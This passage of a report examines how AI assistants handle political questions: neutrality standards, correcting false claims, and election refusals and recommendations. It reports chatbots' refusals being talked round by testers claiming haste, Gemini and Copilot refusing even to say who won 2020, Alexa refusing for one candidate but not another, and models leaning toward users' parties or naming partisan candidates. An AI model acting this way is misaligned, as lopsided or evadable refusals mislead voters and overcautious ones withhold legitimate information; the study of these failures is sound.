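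Participants also rated whether each answer was fair. On average, they rated the balanced answer at most 2% lower than one that argued only their own side. Stray and colleagues present this as a sign that balance has little downside. It also means that people find a one-sided answer they agree with about as fair as a balanced one. A company would therefore learn very little by asking only an answer's sympathisers whether it was fair, which is a good reason to ask both sides.

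Four of the five models' default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives, and GPT's had the largest gap. But GPT's balanced answers scored 0.08 higher than its defaults with conservatives and only 0.03 lower with liberals. A model's default lean therefore depends partly on its instructions, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also found, and a company could reduce it without building a new model. The evidence from balanced answers covers only GPT, because the other four models wrote none, and all five models now have newer versions.

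Grok had almost no lean on average, but that doesn't make it the most neutral assistant. Its default answers reached the Pareto frontier on only one of 20 issues. On the other 19, some other answer did better with one side and no worse with the other. Its near-zero average also hid leans in both directions. Liberals preferred its answers on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives preferred those on deportation and taxing the wealthy. A voter who asked the tax question would therefore have received an answer that conservatives preferred.

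All these ratings came from people paid to judge short answers to someone else's question. Someone who asked the question may be less patient with an answer that gives half its length to the other side.

### Can both sides approve of a bad answer?

Two groups could both approve of a wrong answer, such as one saying that each group's tax plan would pay for itself.

Stray and colleagues reply that their standard is for disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, not factual questions such as whether the climate is changing. They add that most policy disputes involve both. They expect each side to withdraw its approval when an answer misleads readers in the other side's favour, and cite research in which partisan motives helped crowds check facts. But they haven't tested whether the standard makes answers more accurate, and leave that to future work.

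Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' debater experiment were poor at noticing inaccurate claims, which gives some reason to doubt the reply. This doesn't refute it, because an opponent may look harder for mistakes than someone having a friendly conversation. But an opponent has no motive to challenge an error that makes both sides look good, so anyone using maximum equal approval would still need a separate check on accuracy.

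The standard can also leave people out. Some voters might reject both tax plans because they want to cut spending, or to tax land instead of income. If researchers surveyed only supporters of the two plans, an answer could get a perfect score without mentioning spending cuts or a land tax.

The formula can accommodate more sides, and Stray and colleagues suggest a way to find them. An algorithm would group people by their opinions and choose a fixed number of positions to represent them. With n people and k positions, any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views would be guaranteed representation. With 1,000 people and four positions, the group would need at least 250 people. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. Even with five, the threshold would be 20%, so a view held by 15% of the population would not be guaranteed representation.

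When neutrality is measured by equal approval from each side, small groups that count as a side gain a lot, because their approval matters as much as the majority's. Stray and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that equal treatment preserves existing inequalities of power. They also argue that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side to a different source, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. These replies are more convincing for a broad dispute about taxes than for one about a small minority's rights, because the minority may be too small to count as a side. The researchers accept that equal approval won't always be the right measure.

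Stray cites Mouffe in support of the idea, although her distrust of consensus might seem to count against it. Stray argues that democracies should treat people with repugnant views as adversaries and not exclude them from politics. The balanced answers in PARETO also kept the disagreement visible by giving each side its own paragraph and ending with the trade-offs, without proposing a compromise. But under the formula, wording that pleased both sides by blurring their differences could score just as well.

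Finally, the results come only from an online panel in the United States that was younger and more female than the country's population. Stray and colleagues reply that their definition doesn't depend on American parties or a single left–right scale, and they would like others to try it elsewhere. Their data partly support this, since even among Americans, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether someone was generally liberal or conservative. But the study's simple design relied on issues with two recognisable sides. In a country with six parties in parliament, researchers would first have to decide how many sides an issue such as tax has.

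## When should an assistant say that a political claim is false?

Maximum equal approval is a standard for disputes about values, but whether fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election is a question of fact. If a voter asks it, an answer with one paragraph for each side would mislead them. An assistant should give the answer to a settled question and set out the competing answers to an open one, so it first has to decide which kind it has been asked.

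Teachers face the same decision, and philosophers of education have argued about it for half a century. They distinguish directive teaching, which aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, from non-directive teaching, which aims only to help pupils understand it (Tillson, 2017, *When to teach for belief*).

### Tests for an open question

Disagreement is the simplest test of whether a claim is open to debate, but it is too permissive because somebody disputes almost everything. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, points out that this test would permit a 2014 assignment in which Californian eighth-graders had to examine whether the Holocaust happened.

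In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed a stricter test, the *epistemic criterion*, which counts a question as open if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. By "reason" Dearden meant the knowledge, standards and methods of checking that people have developed by a given time, so an open question can become settled. People could once reasonably disagree, for instance, about what the far side of the moon looked like. Michael Hand, who defends the criterion, argues that a teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree teaches pupils that consensus, rather than evidence, justifies a belief.

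Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied American high school classes, consider a question open if it has traction on ballots, in courts and legislatures, in party platforms or in political movements. Jordan (2021) summarises this *political criterion* in *Engaging controversy in the classroom*. They want to prepare students for the debates they will meet as citizens. But Hess told the education magazine *Kappan* that empirical questions, which observation or experiment can answer, need separate treatment. She considers it settled that people are causing climate change, but sees what to do about it as an open question.

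Under the *public-values criterion*, a question is controversial when the principles of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties, entail no answer to it (Petrovic, 2016, *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*). Petrovic and Hand call this the political criterion, which makes the literature confusing. On this view, whether women should have the vote would be settled even if a movement campaigned to take it away. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably also should have answered directly, by this criterion, when Fisher and colleagues asked it about universal human rights.

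Hand objects that public values limit what a state may force on people, not what a school may teach. Aldridge's *Reading Task*, a guide to one of Hand's papers, gives the example of healthy eating. The state shouldn't dictate anyone's diet, but a school can still encourage pupils to eat well. This is a good argument about schools, but it is weaker for assistants because their adult users have not asked a company to educate them.

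### Fraud, rent control and abortion

The criteria give different answers on three questions that voters might well ask:

| Question | Epistemic criterion | Political criterion | Public-values criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did fraud decide the 2020 US presidential election? | Settled: no | Open by public traction alone; settled if evidence comes first | Gives no answer |
| Does rent control reduce housing supply? | Largely settled: usually yes | Open by public traction alone; largely settled if evidence comes first | Gives no answer |
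| Should abortion be legal? | Open, though some on each side deny it | Open | Disputed |

Courts rejected dozens of lawsuits over the 2020 result. Georgia's hand recount confirmed Joe Biden's win there. Donald Trump's own attorney general, William Barr, said the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the outcome. By the epistemic criterion, an assistant should call the claim that fraud decided the election false. But the claim has featured in lawsuits, legislatures and campaign speeches, so it has plenty of public traction. Jordan accepts that if enough people to carry an election disagree about something, it is politically open, however conclusive the evidence. Hess avoids this result by treating empirical questions separately. An assistant can then say that fraud did not decide the election and still treat voter ID laws as an open question, as Hess and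 McAvoy do. Public values are little help here, because they require officials to respect an honest count but don't establish who won it.

Claims about rent control are less clear-cut. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian found in a 2019 study of San Francisco that landlords whose buildings came under rent control reduced the rental housing they supplied by 15%, partly by selling to owner-occupiers. The policy also helped existing tenants stay in their homes. The size of the effect on supply depends on the law too, since developers have less reason to stop building if new buildings are exempt. An assistant could therefore say that rent control usually reduces supply, explain what the effect depends on, and leave open whether protecting current tenants justifies the loss of rental housing.

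Both sides of the abortion debate can give serious reasons, one based on a woman's control over her own body and the other on the moral status of the fetus. The public-values criterion doesn't settle the matter, because supporters of legal abortion appeal to the public values of liberty and equality, while opponents appeal to an equal right to life, which they also claim as a public value. Aldridge notes that, according to Hand, philosophers disagree about which values the state is committed to.

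The most defensible approach for an assistant is probably to use the epistemic criterion for factual claims and the political criterion for most questions about what a society should do. Hand goes further, arguing that there is no reasonable case for thinking homosexual acts wrong, so teachers should teach that they are acceptable. Many readers will agree with the conclusion, but the same method would let an AI company treat as settled any moral question on which it found one side's arguments weak. Public values could still justify a narrow exception, so that an assistant would not have to give the case for slavery balanced treatment.

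Some questions will be hard to classify as open or settled under any rule. Hess and McAvoy describe same-sex marriage as "in the tip" when their book appeared, meaning that it was moving from open to settled. Some of the teachers they studied already wanted to treat it as settled. Bertucio observes that opponents of same-sex marriage saw declaring the question settled as just another tactic in the dispute.

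### When balance misleads

In journalism, false balance means giving two positions similar weight although the evidence strongly favours one. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations could explain it. The reporters had followed the normal journalistic rule of quoting both sides, but their coverage made climate scientists look far more divided than they were. The study did not measure what readers came to believe. The evidence on warming was also weaker in 1988 than in 2002, so balance was easier to defend in the earlier articles.

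An assistant trained to be even-handed could present unequal evidence as equal. Suppose one user asks for the best evidence that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, and another asks for the best evidence that it didn't. An honest assistant would give the second user stronger evidence, but a test that rewards equally strong evidence for both sides could give it a lower score for doing so.

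An assistant should not hint at the answer while presenting itself as neutral. Jordan describes a teacher, Joel Kushner, who asked a class to debate whether US military intelligence should use torture. Kushner later realised that the reading list had steered students towards saying no. Hess and McAvoy called this manipulation and thought it was wrong because he had presented the question as open. By the same reasoning, an assistant with good grounds for thinking a claim is false should say so openly, so that the user can challenge it.

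### Do people accept the correction?

Much of the evidence comes from research on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought people believed these theories for reasons that evidence could do little to change. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked participants to describe a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. Over three rounds of conversation, GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory and responded to the evidence each person had given. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

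*Science*, which had published the paper, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had found inconsistencies in how they screened participants and a coding error that had added extra rows to the public data. They released a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 first reported, and the reduction in conspiracy beliefs is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students at Dartmouth College have reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The errors are embarrassing for a prize-winning paper, but they don't appear to threaten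 its main finding.

The original team has also tried to find out why the conversations work. In the first of two new experiments, with 1,290 Americans, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. These were some of the results:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI argues against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
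| The AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI gives much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly less effective than the standard one. Informing people seems to be enough, so an assistant can correct a false claim without campaigning against it. The comparison is imprecise, though, and informing could plausibly have been anywhere from 3.7 points less effective than the standard version to 4.9 points more effective.

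In the second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 after an unrelated one. A single message that addressed the person's own theory lowered it by 11.8 points. This is encouraging for ordinary use, where someone may ask only one question.

Most believers did not change their minds, however. The standard conversation in the second experiment reduced average belief from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23% of those who started above the midpoint ended below it. Participants had also agreed to take part in a study, which the most committed believers may never do.

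Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human, so deference to machines doesn't explain the effect. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, people with more trust in AI changed their beliefs more, but those with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points.

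### When people think the chatbot is on the other side

Distrusting AI in general is different from suspecting that it supports the opposing party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of that suspicion in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the bias-warning experiment mentioned earlier. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that, according to the researchers, conflicted with the consensus among economists. These included the beliefs that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing and that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to persuade each person of the economists' view, without deception, in a three-round conversation.

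Before the conversation, one group read a general caution that AI can be biased, and a control group saw no message about bias. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and one of these also read about Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. The material about Altman included real donations and photographs. Republicans read about his donation to Biden's re-election effort and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

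On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 with the milder partisan warning and 0.86 with the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore made the drop 28% smaller than in the control group (plausible range 16% to 40%). Among people who had strongly held the belief, 34% of the control group reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who read the stronger warning. The chatbot was also less persuasive with either partisan warning than with the general caution.

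Every group discussed its mistaken belief with the chatbot, so part of the 1.20-point fall might have happened without any conversation. If so, the stronger warning removed more than 28% of the chatbot's true effect. People who read this warning stayed interested and wrote and argued more, but afterwards they were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

Politicians can therefore weaken a correction by attacking the chatbot that makes it, though they are unlikely to eliminate its effect. Companies also have a practical reason to keep their assistants from taking sides on open questions. If an assistant takes a side on abortion, the people it offends may listen less when it tells them who won an election. The experiment didn't test this, but the effect of the warnings makes it plausible.

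The choice of topics also shows how hard it is to tell which claims are purely factual. One of the six "misconceptions" is that the federal government *should* cut spending in hard times as a household does. Another starts by calling trade deficits "bad". Economists can say a good deal about the effects of spending cuts and trade deficits, but neither statement is purely factual. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 determine the consensus on each topic.

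### Who decides what is settled?

If assistants correct political claims, their makers effectively decide which questions are settled. Dearden saw the same problem in schools, where serious people can disagree about whether a matter is controversial at all, and wondered whether the outcome depends on "who is finally in a position to enforce his view". An AI company's mistake would also reach far more people than a teacher's. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that models can promote conspiracy beliefs as well as reduce them, so the ability to change minds is not a safeguard.

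Bertucio thinks the problem is severe for moral questions. Drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, Bertucio argues that people now reason about morality from premises that can't be measured against each other, so anyone who declares a moral question closed is only stating a preference. Hand is more optimistic, noting that conscientious people have reached rational agreement on many moral questions. But Bertucio accepts that Dearden's account of reason causes fewer problems for empirical questions. The objection therefore gives companies a strong reason not to treat abortion as a closed question, but a much weaker reason to stay neutral about a vote count. Companies also can't avoid taking a position on the fraud claim, because presenting it as an open question implies that the evidence hasn't settled it.

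Showing sources is one way to limit this power. Costello and colleagues found that belief fell more when the AI cited more sources and experts, but they did not assign citations at random, so something else about those conversations may have caused this. Forum AI found that impressive citations can hide errors, so sources are useful only if readers can check them. For the 2020 election, an assistant could link to court rulings and official recounts, so that users don't have to trust the company or a fact-checker.

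An assistant can show the difference between the vote count and rent control by stating its confidence. It can be almost certain about the vote count and say that the answer on rent control depends on the type of law. It should also give the evidence behind a consensus, because experts make mistakes. Jordan cites an article in *The Atlantic* which argued that the US public health agency had relied on a flawed study for its advice on masks in schools. An assistant that had named the study would have been easier to correct than one that had only cited the experts. But an assistant that hedged every answer to protect itself would bring back false balance.

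Separating facts from values further limits the company's role. An assistant can correct a false claim about the medical risks of abortion without saying whether abortion should be legal. The separation is never complete, because a long list of corrections to one side's claims can amount to an argument for the other side.

Tillson's version of the epistemic criterion could help keep such lists short. It applies only to "momentous" claims, where a false belief has serious consequences. An assistant could use a similar rule when nobody has asked it to check anything. If a user wants help with a message that gives the wrong polling day, the assistant should point out the mistake, because someone could miss their chance to vote. It can leave a politician's exaggerated boast in the same message uncorrected.

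Outsiders can also test whether a company applies its standard to both sides, by checking whether its assistant requires equally strong evidence before correcting either one. DiGiuseppe and Robison deliberately chose beliefs that did not all suit one party. An assistant that tells conservatives that tax cuts rarely pay for themselves should be just as direct with progressives about rent control and housing supply, if the evidence is equally strong. Testers should not expect equal numbers of corrections, because one party's politicians may be making more false claims at the time.

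## Should an assistant refuse election questions or recommend candidates?

A company that doubts its assistant will get political claims right can have it refuse all election questions. Google and Microsoft came close to this around the 2024 elections. In December 2023 Google announced limits on which election questions its chatbot, now called Gemini, would answer, and during 2024 it applied them in countries holding elections. PhoneArena's *When it comes to the election, Siri, Alexa, and Gemini were outclassed* quotes Gemini's standard reply that it couldn't help "with responses on elections and political figures right now". Microsoft's Copilot also declined to answer many election questions and sent users to search results.

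These limits also blocked questions with settled answers. Wired reported in June 2024 that neither Gemini nor Copilot gave an answer when asked who had won the 2020 US presidential election.

Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Google had started letting Gemini and AI Mode, a chat version of its search engine, answer election questions, but still left AI text out of election results on its default search page. Microsoft does not appear to have updated its election plans for the midterms. Most assistants now discuss candidates and parties freely and refuse only to say whom to vote for, at least when a user first asks.

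### What refusal protects against

The companies had good reason to worry about errors. PBS reported that in a test in early 2024, four of five chatbots wrongly said Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before an election. Nevada has allowed registration on election day since 2019.

Such mistakes have become less common but still occur. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a study of seven AI products, run for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in October 2026 were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

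Errors of this kind justify only a narrow refusal. If an assistant declines to state a registration deadline and links to the election office instead, the voter loses almost nothing, because the official page has the right answer. But no official page explains which of two tax plans would suit a family with two children, and most people in Pew's October survey wanted a chatbot to tell them about candidates' positions.

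Another reason to refuse is that an assistant talks to so many people. If it favours one candidate in a close race, it may give the same push to everyone who asks, and refusing is the surest way to avoid this. Recommending candidates would also look like meddling. AI companies have a financial interest in who writes the laws on AI, so people could see a recommendation as part of the company's lobbying even if nobody there had intended it. Such suspicion can make people discount an assistant's other answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who thought ChatGPT favoured the other party accepted less of what it told them about economics. Both arguments are much stronger against recommending a candidate than against explaining what the candidates propose.

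### Who loses when an assistant won't answer

Refusing to answer election questions does the most harm when voters have little other information. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Robert Siebelink, a Californian who felt overwhelmed by 61 candidates for governor and worked through the ballot with Claude in under half an hour. Rikki Powers in Baltimore used to spend about 20 hours on research. This time she spent one hour and checked some of the links.

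As with errors, whether an assistant helps depends largely on what voters would otherwise have done. Powers could have managed without one, but someone who would have guessed or left the local races blank probably gained. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times, which first published the story, that most voters are unlikely to spend hours in a county clerk's office. A year earlier, Velez would have sent voters to a search engine instead, but no longer thought that was clearly better.

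A refusal also doesn't send people to a neutral source. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories roughly three-quarters of the time. In the article, Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, notes that traditional search was never perfectly useful or neutral. The test covered propaganda, so it is weak evidence of how well chatbots compare school board candidates, but a voter whom an assistant refuses to help may well end up reading something worse.

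Refusals can also be unfair. In 2024 Amazon's Alexa declined to give reasons for voting for Donald Trump, saying it couldn't promote a candidate, and then gave reasons for voting for Kamala Harris. Amazon called this an error and corrected it. An assistant may also refuse less reliably in some languages. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* says that the group's researchers got Microsoft to make Copilot's election safeguards work much more reliably in German. Before that, German voters had weaker protection than Microsoft intended.

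Bernard doubts that refusing a political question is a sign of political bias, although OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals against their models. That doubt is reasonable if the assistant refuses everyone alike. As the Alexa case shows, a bias test should check whether the assistant refuses one side more often than the other. The total number of refusals measures helpfulness, and a company could reduce it without making the assistant fairer.

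### Refusals that give way

Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours one September evening going over his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, and NPR published parts of the conversation. ChatGPT had previously refused to discuss politics with him. This time it declined to tell him how to vote but offered to research the candidates using criteria he chose. Johnson usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Trump's movement, and he leans left on immigration. When he asked about immigration in the Senate race, ChatGPT listed the Republican's record and explained that the Democrat had published less detail, so it had avoided "assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence". This careful answer was more useful than a refusal or a recommendation would have been.

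Other voters got a name. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined. She then asked it to find progressive groups' voter guides and suggest strategic options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman, to help keep a Republican out of the top two. (Bass and Raman both went through, so in the event the Republican was not the threat she had feared.)

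NPR tested how easily users can get around refusals. It asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about five New York races, posing as a liberal concerned about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulation and an independent concerned about the cost of living. All five chatbots declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying that the user was in a hurry, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave both the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates. Tim Chambers, who worked on the study of voting information, told NPR that his team calls these "leaky refusals".

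OpenAI objected that the test sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) partly supports this objection. The Princeton project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and sent its questions through their accounts in the last days of the campaign. Some questions asked directly for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living mattered most. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to such questions.

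The results differ because the Princeton researchers sent prepared questions, while NPR kept pushing. Taylor and a Georgia voter in the New York Times story also kept pushing, so real voters sometimes behave like NPR's testers. It is unclear how many do. Anthropic told NPR that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude during one week of September. Even if the number is small, a refusal that users can get around is hard to defend, because people who know how to rephrase a request get a recommendation and others don't, while the company can still say that its assistant doesn't recommend candidates.

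The Princeton audit also found a lean that a rule against endorsements would not catch. The researchers asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small shift, though individual answers sometimes moved much further. One Michigan Democrat, who said that protecting democracy mattered most, got an answer rated neutral with memory off but a recommendation for the Democratic candidate with memory on. These figures are preliminary, and the answers were rated by AI models, though the models did not know which answers had used memory.

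### What two models chose when told to pick

In June 2026 Bernard cited a newspaper report that Grok would "happily endorse candidates". NPR later reported that Grok told a tester it couldn't and wouldn't say whom to vote for, but then produced "a simple, quick list".

Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran a much larger test in October. It used the interface that software developers use, not the consumer apps. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), the researchers asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in each race, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts. Both models could search the web, and each answered three times for each of 479 races:

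| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Named the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) uses the wrong denominator. Among answers that named a candidate from one of the two main parties, Grok chose Republicans 92% of the time and GPT chose Democrats 97% of the time. Among all answers, Grok named the Republican 66% of the time and GPT named the Democrat 75% of the time. Both models refused more than a fifth of the time, despite being instructed to answer.

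GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models weren't just naming the likely winner. The question also didn't mention the voter's priorities, so the answers couldn't have been based on them.

Search results may explain part of Grok's lean. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results behind 39% of its answers. When the researchers switched search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because the researchers changed two things at once, the cause remains uncertain. Grok's lean also may not be stable. In November 2025 the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok recommended voting Democratic when a writer gave it sample ballots.

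OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and Convovo found that both consumer apps refused the same question. The study therefore shows what the models could recommend if the apps stopped refusing, or if another business built a voting guide on one of the models and told it to be decisive. It doesn't show that millions of voters received these recommendations.

### How a voting advice application finds a match

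Voters in many countries already use voting advice applications, which match their responses to policy statements with the parties' positions. Researchers, journalists or civic groups prepare the statements and record the positions in advance.

A simple version codes agreement as +1, a neutral answer as 0 and disagreement as −1. Suppose there are three statements and two parties:

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B |
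|---|---|---|---|
| The state should pay for childcare | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| The top rate of income tax should rise | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| The tax on food should rise | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The application adds up the differences between the voter and each party. Party A differs from the voter only on the top rate, by 1 point. Party B differs by 2 points on childcare and by 1 on the food tax, which makes 3. The largest possible difference on one statement is 2, so on three statements it is 6. The match is the share of that maximum which is left over:

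match = 1 − (total difference ÷ largest possible difference)

For party A this is 1 − 1/6, or 83%, and for party B it is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

The method is simple enough to check by hand, but it isn't neutral. Suppose the designers add two statements on which the voter agrees with party B and takes the opposite side from party A. Party A now differs from the voter by 5 points out of 10 and party B by 3, so the matches become 50% and 70%, and the application recommends party B instead of party A. Counting one statement double, as many applications let voters do, also changes the percentages. The designers therefore have real influence through their choice of statements. But everyone can see the statements, and a party that thinks the application has misstated its position can point to the line and ask for a correction.

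A chatbot given the same views in ordinary prose has to infer what the voter meant, find out where the parties stand, and decide how much each issue should count. It may do this well, but it usually has no fixed list of party positions or issue weights that anyone could inspect, and it may answer differently if asked again. Its explanation may sound convincing without describing how it reached its recommendation.

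### What happened in the Netherlands and Japan

The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat) the views of fictitious voters, based on positions from two established Dutch voting aids, and asked which party fitted best. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's right-wing PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. The chatbots almost never chose some smaller parties, including the Christian Democrats, even when a voter's views exactly matched one of those parties' positions.

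A chatbot that disagrees with a voting aid isn't necessarily wrong, because the aid is only one way to measure a match. But when a voter holds all of a party's recorded positions, almost any sensible method should put that party first. The authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice and called on their makers to prevent this use.

A larger study found a similar pattern in Japan, where voters were already turning to AI, according to The Star's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election* (2026). Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during the 2026 lower house election. Changing a profile's policy views moved recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing details such as age or sex moved them by 7 points at most,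 so the models weren't simply stereotyping. But when profiles had left-leaning views, all five models converged on the Communist Party, which is one of several left-of-centre parties in Japan.

The researchers suspect, according to a summary by the research centre Stanford APARC, that such advice may depend as much on which sources a model can retrieve as on its training. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, in Hall's newsletter freesystems, adds that some campaign sites stay open to the AI companies that news organisations block, and that models that avoid appearing biased then repeat the campaigns' claims without judging them. If this is right, training a model to be even-handed won't fix its recommendations. A party could improve its chances of being recommended by publishing more pages, and Velez expects the same advantage for American candidates who are more vocal in the local press and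 on social media. Voting advice applications don't give parties this advantage, because they record one position per party on each statement, however many web pages the party has.

### A toolkit that withholds the verdict

Voting advice applications work badly when a party is choosing its own candidate, as Villaplana and Malý (2026) point out in *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections*. The contenders often agree on most policies, so matching voters to them on policy can't separate them, and primaries come at such short notice that there is no time to record everyone's positions.

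Their alternative, PRIMARYCAN, is a long set of free instructions that a voter pastes into an assistant with web search. The assistant profiles each candidate in 120 to 150 words, covering who they are, what they are known for, and their main strength and weakness. It adds a comparison table and a short passage on what the choice comes down to. The instructions forbid it to recommend a candidate or predict the winner. If the voter presses for a recommendation, it is supposed to reply that the decision is the voter's.

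Several of the rules address problems found in the other chatbot tests. The assistant must attribute its factual claims to public sources and say whether the evidence on each candidate is abundant, moderate or scarce, which makes it harder for a candidate to look better just because of publicity. It must judge all candidates by the same criteria, though the results may differ. If only one candidate faces a court case, the assistant reports it and doesn't invent a matching fault for the other. Voters can use a second set of instructions to have a different model audit the result, because testing showed that a model misses some of its own systematic errors.

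A refusal rule can also block useful analysis. In an early version, Villaplana and Malý banned "voting verdicts" in general terms, and models sometimes applied the ban to questions such as where an eliminated candidate's supporters might go in a runoff. The current version bans forecasts but explicitly permits an account of the forces that will shape the result.

This is a sensible middle course, but so far the evidence for it is thin. The designers went through six versions and tested the toolkit on five cases, but they have not yet tried it with real voters. The ban on verdicts is only an instruction to a model, and NPR's testers got past similar refusals by claiming to be in a hurry. Naming one "main weakness" for each candidate also leaves the assistant plenty of room to steer voters. Voters have to find the toolkit and paste it in, which people who know little about politics are the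 least likely to do. An AI company could reach those people by building the same rules into its assistant's default answers.

### Applying a voter's priorities or choosing for the voter

People take voting advice from friends, unions and newspapers, and few would say this makes their votes less their own, so it would be odd to forbid an assistant from giving it. But a friend advises a few people and openly has opinions, whereas an assistant answers millions who may think it impartial. An assistant's recommendation should be judged by how much of the choice the voter had made before the assistant named a candidate.

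In Convovo's test, the voter had made no part of the decision, so the model was choosing for the voter. Chris Johnson, the Georgia voter in the New York Times story, had made much of the decision himself. He asked ChatGPT which candidate for governor was the most libertarian and, when it didn't immediately name one, told it to go by voting records. It suggested Brad Raffensperger. Johnson had set the standard and the evidence was public, so he could have checked the answer. If he had, he might have noticed that the voting record was old, because Raffensperger left the state legislature in 2019. Johnson admitted that he "felt a bit lazy" and wasn't sure everything was correct.

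Many requests fall between these two. A voter who cares most about the cost of living has named a priority but not a policy. One candidate may promise tax cuts and another price controls, and choosing between them means taking a view on economics and on who should bear the cost. An assistant that names a candidate supplies that view for the voter. In NPR's test, none of the five chatbots gave the independent concerned about living costs a list of recommendations. That may have been good judgement, or it may only reflect that abortion rights and gun rights are associated with a party in American politics and the cost of living isn't. Either way, the voters who got recommendations were the ones who could most easily have guessed them from the party labels.

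Strategic advice also depends on guesses about how other people will vote. Claude based its advice to Taylor on her stated aim of keeping a Republican out and on a forecast of the race. If an assistant gave thousands of voters the same forecast, it could change the result it was predicting. An assistant can instead explain how a top-two primary works, show the latest polls, and leave the voter to decide how much risk to take.

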